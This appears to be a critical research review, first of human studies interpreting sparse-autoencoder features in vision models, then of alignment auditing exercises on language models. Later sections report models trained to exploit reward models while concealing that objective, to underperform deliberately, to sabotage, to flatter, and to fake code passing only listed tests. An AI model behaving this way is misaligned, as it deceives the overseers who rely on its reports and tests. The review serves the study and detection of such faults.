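For the control, they took two networks from the 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the low-activation reference images but replaced the high-activation ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show almost nothing about what activates the unit, so if the task required that knowledge, participants should have scored 50%. But participants scored significantly higher for both networks, across 2,480 answers from 62 people for ResNet-50 and 1,840 answers from 46 people for ViT-B/32.

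| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |

Subtracting the new baselines reverses the published ranking, and Colin and colleagues conclude that researchers can't compare raw scores across networks. But subtraction is only one way to correct for elimination. Suppose that in a share $k$ of trials the participant recognises what activates the unit and is always right, and that in the rest they fall back on elimination and are right with probability $b$. Overall accuracy $a$ is then $k + (1-k)b$, so

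$$k = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives nearly equal scores of 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. Even the 3.4-point gap left by subtraction could be chance, because the margin of error is about 3.7 points in a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent. The control is good evidence that elimination inflates scores on this task, and by different amounts for different networks, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

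Low-activation images can provide shortcuts, but they can also help to show what a feature responds to. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose which of two photographs activated a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature more strongly. For bird photographs and one of the vision transformers they tested, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when given only high-activation examples and 73.0% when also given low-activation ones. They paired photographs that the network represents as similar, so a giveaway like the corn would have been rare. The problem with the older task is that its two photographs often differ in almost every way.

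### Pointing and describing

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists using information from the other patches. Two of the six models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from photographs with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

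Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the patch activations of a late layer in each model. To choose which SAE features to test, they added a simple classifier on top of each model and ran it on 559 photographs. For each photograph, they took the three features that seemed to contribute most to the classifier's answer. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, compared with 84 units per network in the 2023 study. They tested most features only a few times each, because a pilot had indicated that covering more features makes a model's average more reliable than repeating trials on a few.

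In both tasks, participants first saw a synthetic picture made with MACO and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, each with a heatmap. In the clicking task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to fire. In the description task, they briefly described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks.

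### Scoring a click

The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph, which they made with a method called RISE. It hides random parts of the image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the clicked point, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

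$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a hypothetical example, a feature fires on a bird's eye. A few pixels around the eye have very high values that raise the mean, so 80% of pixels lie below it and $p_\mu = 0.8$. If a participant clicks on the bird's cheek, where the value is higher than at 90% of pixels ($p = 0.9$), the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1/0.2 = 0.75$. A click on a patch of sky with $p = 0.4$ would score 0.25, and a click on the pixel with the highest value would score 1.

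Clicking on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance. Clicking at random actually scores $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.35 in this example. The scale therefore slightly penalises features with small hot spots. This can't explain the study's main result, because the models with the most concentrated features did best.

A bigger worry is that people don't click at random. The researchers chose features that help a classifier name the object in a photograph, so many of these features probably fire on that object. A participant who ignored the reference images and always clicked on the main object might do quite well. In the two-square task, a similar rule was right about 63% of the time. Colin and colleagues report no version of the clicking task with uninformative references, although they had used that control to criticise the older task.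 Without it, we can't tell how much of a score reflects knowledge of the feature. Clicking on the main object could also work better for some models than others, for example if features in the models trained on labels fire on it more often.

### The six models

Colin and colleagues computed two scores for the descriptions. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and small crops from the feature's nine photographs, measured with a version of CLIP that can compare images with text. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. The table gives the median click, plausibility and agreement scores, and the average confidence.

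| Model | Learned from | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

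ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on clicks, plausibility and agreement. However, the photographs and categories all came from ImageNet, which may favour models trained on category labels.

DINOv2 had the highest average confidence rating and the lowest click score. Participants rated their confidence in the description task, so the ratings don't show that people felt sure about bad clicks. But DINOv2 also had the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility, which come from the same descriptions as the confidence ratings. A study that measured only confidence would have ranked DINOv2 first. The average confidence ratings for all six models lie within 0.3 points of each other, so such a study might also have concluded that the models hardly differ.

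Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' claim that interpretability is "orthogonal" to performance. They base it on finding no significant correlation between any of their measures and how well the models classify or segment images. But the correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with more accurate models being much harder to interpret.

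They found that click scores were higher for models whose features fire in small, concentrated areas (a correlation of 0.91). They measured this concentration on the same kind of heatmap used to score the clicks, so some of the correlation could come from the heatmaps. That explanation is less convincing for the plausibility of descriptions, which correlated with concentration even more strongly (0.99).

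It is also unclear whether these features belong to the models or to the particular SAEs. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, only about half the features from CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close counterpart, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Keeping only the features that recurred changed each model's median click score by at most 0.033, so the comparison between models doesn't depend on the features that failed to recur. A vision transformer with random weights would have been a useful control, since SAEs trained on language models with random weights also produce features that are easy to label.

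### Another heatmap as the answer key

A RISE heatmap is an explanation that could also be wrong. To check whether their results depended on RISE, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. The two methods mostly agree on a feature's hottest spot. When they treated HSIC's peak as a click and scored it with RISE, the median score was between 0.89 and 0.95 for every model.

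With HSIC as the answer key, all six models scored lower:

| Model | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |

Colin and colleagues conclude from this that the main pattern isn't specific to RISE, but the results only partly support that. ViT-B stays first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 0.064 to 0.014. ViT-S falls from second to fourth, and SigLIP replaces DINOv2 in last place. The finding that people can locate ViT-B's features better than those of DINOv2 and SigLIP looks solid, but ViT-B's advantage over DINOv3 and CLIP depends much more on the choice of heatmap.

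The check may be slightly biased against HSIC, because participants had learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps and may have learned patterns specific to that method. A cleaner test would show HSIC heatmaps to a new group and score their clicks with HSIC. But both methods alter the image and measure the activation, so they may share errors that swapping one for the other can't reveal.

Researchers don't need to estimate where a feature fires, because the SAE gives an exact activation for every patch. But a transformer's layers mix information between patches, so a feature can fire in a different place from the part of the image that makes it fire, as Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) showed in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. In one of their examples, a feature they call "Despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor. By tracing the activation back to the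 input, they found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and that the feature fires only when a frowning face is also present.

Han and colleagues judged by eye which of the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP model had this mismatch. They found hardly any in the early layers but about 14% at layer 22, near the end of the network. Colin and colleagues also took their features from late layers. For a feature like "Despair", a participant who clicks on the pills should do well on a RISE heatmap, since hiding the pills lowers the activation, but would be wrong about which patch is active. The clicking task is therefore closer to a test of whether people know what makes a feature fire, which is arguably more useful to know.

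### Checking a description without asking the network

Colin and colleagues also rescored the descriptions with six other models that compare images with text. Scores for individual descriptions correlated with the original ones at between 0.70 and 0.91, according to the paper's table. ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP always came last, even when a version of SigLIP did the scoring. So ViT-B's lead over the foundation models doesn't depend on any one scorer. The order among the foundation models is less certain. CLIP ranked first among them when CLIP was the scorer, but below both DINO models when BLIP was.

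These substitutes all measure whether the words fit the photographs, without access to the feature itself. In one example, the researchers compared "stingray" with "stingray's bulging eyes", which they believed captured the feature better. On the crops, the longer description scored 0.29 and the shorter one 0.261, a larger difference than the one between ViT-B and SigLIP. But the longer description would still score higher if the feature responded to the mottled skin around the eyes instead.

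Gu and colleagues show that photographs often leave this kind of doubt. They found pairs of SAE features that fire on nearly the same images and regions but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. For another feature, the examples suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's position or birds in flight. When the researchers raised the feature's activation and turned the altered activations back into a picture, the tail became whiter. Adding such pictures to the high- and low-activation examples improved the language model's choices in seven of eight settings, though by less than two percentage points. The method is also imprecise. When the researchers ran altered pictures through the network again, the intended patch feature had moved in the right direction only 64% of the time.

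Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer can't provide ground truth. They argue that nobody can test free-form descriptions directly, because there is no reliable way to match words to features in the vision models. But researchers could give one participant's description to another, ask them to predict which new photographs activate the feature, and score the predictions against the measured activations.

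### Does naming a feature show that it drives the prediction?

The researchers chose features by their estimated importance, which makes this study more relevant to predictions than the earlier ones on randomly chosen units. They estimated each feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score changes with it. If the score were a weighted sum of the features, switching a feature off would lower the score by exactly this product. They cite earlier work in which this estimate did well inside networks, but don't report switching the features off to confirm it. They also trained the classifier that produces the score themselves, so a feature that matters to it may matter less in other uses of DINOv2 or CLIP.

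The evidence about importance did not come from the participants. Suppose a feature raises the score for "traffic light" and everyone describes it as "red light". If it responds to round shapes in a dark frame, the importance estimate is right and the description is plausible, but the colour doesn't drive the prediction. Researchers could test this by changing the light from red to blue and checking whether the feature's activation and the class score both fall.

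*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* keeps these two kinds of evidence separate.

In that 2025 paper, 16 non-experts rated SAE features and raw neurons without knowing which was which, and found the features easier to interpret at every layer. The researchers separately tested how much of a class score a small set of selected features could account for. In a vision transformer trained on labels, the average across set sizes was 94% when they selected features using corrected gradients, 74% with ordinary gradients, and 30% for random sets. Selecting with ordinary gradients can therefore miss important features when the gradients pass through many layers. This is probably a smaller problem for Colin and colleagues, whose features come from late layers.

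### Two other studies of SAE features with people

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used people to validate a computed score. The score is high when the images that activate a unit are similar, as measured by a separate vision model. They showed 71 online workers pairs of image grids, each with the 16 photographs that most activated one unit, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs and took the majority.

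The majority agreed with the score for 55.7% of pairs when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 93.5% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9 (an appendix table gives 100% for that group). This is good evidence that the score tracks what people see as similar, but it offers little evidence about whether people know what a unit responds to, because the workers never had to name the common theme or predict anything. If a unit responds to the eucalyptus leaves behind koalas, its grid will look just as focused as that of a unit that responds to koalas.

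The paper's evidence about what the units do comes from an experiment without participants. Pach and colleagues connected an SAE to a model that answers questions about images, gave the model a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. The photographs that most activated one unit showed pencils, and as the researchers raised that unit's activation, the poem turned into one about pencils.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller study with a better standard for scoring answers. Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with the feature's low, medium or high activation, and described what the feature responds to. They then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five picked at random. The researchers scored these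 predictions against the SAE's own activations, so they needed neither a heatmap method nor a model to judge the wording of the descriptions.

The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.51 for a feature that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. People can therefore learn enough from five examples to predict roughly where these two features fire. But the researchers kept only 16 of the 21 participants, those who had given a reasonably specific description of at least one feature. Leaving out people who wrote "I don't know" makes sense for checking an automatic method, but it probably overstates how well people in general understand the features.

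The study's main purpose was to check whether a language model could replace the participants. Across 14 of the photographs, the model's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Even a more precise estimate would show only that people and the model find the same photographs difficult. Because the study used only two features, it can't show that the model would rank features by interpretability as people do.

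Chiaburu and colleagues compared this automatic prediction score with the similarity score from the 2025 study across many SAEs and found no clear correlation. In DINOv2, they compared SAE features with the network's raw units. The raw units did better on similarity at all four layers tested, and the SAE features did better on prediction.

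## Auditing exercises: finding a hidden behaviour in a language model

In most studies of SAE features, participants answer questions about one feature at a time. In an auditing exercise, investigators, who may be people or AI agents, look for a fault that could be anywhere in a language model's behaviour. Researchers first train the fault into the model, much as others planted cues in image classifiers. They then give the model to the investigators without telling them what the fault is, and score their answers against the fault they trained in. If investigators find the fault more often with a tool than without it, the tool has helped them.

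### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high ratings from reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the language model learned to exploit them. The researchers also trained it not to admit its objective.

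Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts that got round the model's secrecy. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed to find the objective.

The three successes are good evidence that the task is possible, because nobody would guess such a specific objective by luck, but they are weak evidence about why the teams succeeded. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth can't separate the contribution of interpretability from that of the data.

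The training data may have contributed a great deal. In a later essay, *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks points out that some of the training documents more or less state what is wrong with the model. An investigator who finds one of them understands most of the problem without looking at the model's activations.

The exercise also couldn't measure false alarms, because its only model had a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The team classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three normal models. In a second phase, when it could also train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. One team's result can't establish a detection rate, as Taylor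 and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that a suspicious investigator can misclassify most of the models they examine.

That team didn't use SAEs. The researchers tried them afterwards, when they knew the answers, and remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped. Some of the most active features in the two underperforming models looked suspicious, with labels about programming errors or hedging. But the researchers had made both from an ordinary model, and on the same tests that model's most active feature had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't openly refused anything. An investigator could easily have taken that as a sign that the ordinary model was underperforming.

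A person working with an AI agent did much better in a 2026 exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two normal ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which probably made them easier to catch.

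### AI agents in place of the teams

Auditing exercises with human participants are hard to repeat, because few people have the skills and those who have learned the answer can't take part again. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools over many steps, starts each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can run it many times with a given tool and many times without it.

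Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that attempted the same task as the four teams and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings. Tools for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were key to success.

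This provides the comparison that the human exercise lacked, and Marks suggests it may be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability is becoming useful for such work. However, it comes from a single model, the one whose training documents reveal the answer. The researchers also used this model to improve the agent and to test it, so the success rates may be too high.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

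*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on many more models. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of a model for each. Half of the 56 models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then made each model less likely to confess by training it with one of two methods, one of which was more effective than the other.

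The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under audit in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and configuration.

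| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a given opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
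| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's internals. SAEs and logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words, gave little benefit on any kind of model. On average, the five tools that read or alter internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

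SAEs did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the bias in eight of 16 runs. But the researchers picked this case out of 56 models, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

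Each figure in the table comes from 896 runs, so chance variation between runs would shift it by only about three percentage points either way. That margin applies to these 56 models, but any claim about other faults is based on just 14 behaviours.

The winning tool's score also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, probably because a model trained on documents about its own fault tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

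### Good evidence, wrong answer

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, one tool had the model continue plain text from openings the agent wrote, and the agent never used it in two thirds of runs.

Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read the summaries from the testing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of them it spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Altering the models' activations often produced false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults the models didn't have.

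The agent also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output lacks information. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the outputs directly by asking a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether they pointed to it. This test has the opposite weakness, because hints are much easier to see for someone who knows the answer. The researchers say the gap between the two measures may narrow as agents become more capable.

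### Predicting decisions from a hidden rule

An agent may also succeed with a tool because the tool prompted it to ask better questions, rather than because it revealed something that questions alone couldn't. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a test designed to control for it. The test used 720 small language models trained to make yes or no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields such as colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

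An agent saw ten cases, the model's decision on each, and one tool's output for the same cases. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and another language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. This is forward prediction again, with agents as the participants. In the baseline, the agent saw the ten cases and decisions without any tool output.

Zhong and colleagues also worked out how much a tool could add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $D$ the ten known decisions, $V$ any explanation the model gives of itself, and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor, the tool can raise accuracy by at most

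$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already reveal. If the model's own explanation gives the full rule, the limit is zero. The limit applies only to a perfect predictor, though. A real agent may still benefit from a tool that repeats something it had overlooked.

The researchers therefore trained a third of the models to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a false explanation, and a third without explanations. The agents' accuracy on new cases was:

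| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

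When the model told the truth, asking it worked best. When it did not, gradients and relevance patching, a related method, gave the best results. Both estimate how strongly each field affects the decision. The gains were modest, at about three to five points. A simple program that used only the ten decisions, but assumed the rule was a decision tree, scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as the agent with gradients.

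Because Zhong and colleagues knew every rule, they could also check the tools without an agent. Scores from the two gradient-based methods distinguished the fields in the rule from the others fairly well (above 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores from SAE features were at chance, so the agent's failure to use SAEs doesn't fully explain their poor result in this test. Logit lens scores depended mostly on the field itself, whether or not the model used it.

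### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can test tools on natural behaviours too, if they can find out what causes them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI agent look for surprising answers from ordinary language models and then edit the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

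Another agent then read the original conversation and a claim about an edit, such as that renaming the parameters would change the answer, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools up to five times. One was an SAE, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. No tool improved the estimates over reading the conversation alone. This held for both models under study and for predictor agents from three companies.

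The tools changed the agent's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims that named a real cause.

The result doesn't cover tools that intervene in the network. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these because altering the activations is close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Freezing a filter in NeuralVis or swapping states in PatchLens would have broken the rules. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

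### Whether people would gain as agents do

People and agents both attempted the same task on the hidden-objective model. Three of four human teams succeeded, while the agent failed more often than not, even when the researchers pooled many runs. SAEs and searches of the training data helped both, which is some evidence that agents can identify the tools that help people. But this is only one model, and the agents sometimes struggled in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. Anthropic accepts that this limits what its results can show about human investigators.

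Commenting on Marks's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a tool might help an agent a great deal by sparing it effort or making something obvious that it would otherwise miss. People might gain very little from the same tool, because they could just try harder. A tool could also help people more than it helps an agent. AuditBench's agent received SAE features as filtered lists of labels, and an experienced person who could explore the features freely might have followed up the hint about programming problems.

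Agents are still useful for choosing between versions of a tool when human participants would be too expensive. To claim that a tool helps people, researchers would have to test at least some of the same tools with people on the same models, and check that the tools rank in the same order as they did with agents.

### Implanted faults and natural ones

Researchers usually implant a fault by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this makes faults unrealistically easy to find. They used seven training methods to implant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation is about the military. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, then applied four methods of reading the models' internals.

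These methods revealed the quirk much more easily after some kinds of training than others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into an earlier stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how natural faults arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, likewise report that how a model is trained affects how well interpretability methods recover an implanted behaviour.

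Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that narrow training tends to leave a concept active even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. An investigator can easily notice a concept that seems out of place, such as submarines in the activations for a question about gardening. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so nothing looks out of place.

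This is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues overstate the contrast by citing *AuditBench* as an exercise in which such tools clearly helped. SAEs gave little benefit there, even though the faults were implanted. The two tasks also differ in more than the origin of the behaviour. An auditor has to come up with the right hypothesis, while the agent in the prediction study only had to judge one, so a tool could help with suggesting hypotheses and still be bad at confirming them.

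Marks proposes testing agents on faults that users discovered after a model's release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These faults arose naturally, and researchers already know some of them. The test could show whether an agent finds the known faults, but researchers would have to check separately whether any new fault it reported was real.

### Finding the behaviour without explaining it

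Correctly naming a hidden behaviour shows something about what the model does. In the AI regulation example, the agent got an idea from the SAE's labels and confirmed it with the model's answers. The agent would still have succeeded even if the labels had been wrong about what the features respond to, or if the features had had no influence on the model's opinions.

To test whether the SAE features about regulation cause the bias, the researchers would have to switch them off and see whether the bias disappeared. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of check for the suspicious features in their underperforming models. A placebo condition would instead test whether the biased model's features were what helped the agent, by checking whether it did just as well with SAE features from a model that had no bias.

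Karvonen and colleagues say explicitly that the explanations they test are claims about behaviour, not internal computation. *Pando* gets closer to the mechanism, because its researchers could compare each tool's scores with the fields that the model's rule uses. Even there, a high score shows only that the tool identifies the inputs that matter. The planted rule doesn't specify which units in the network carry it out, so it can't be used to check claims about those units.
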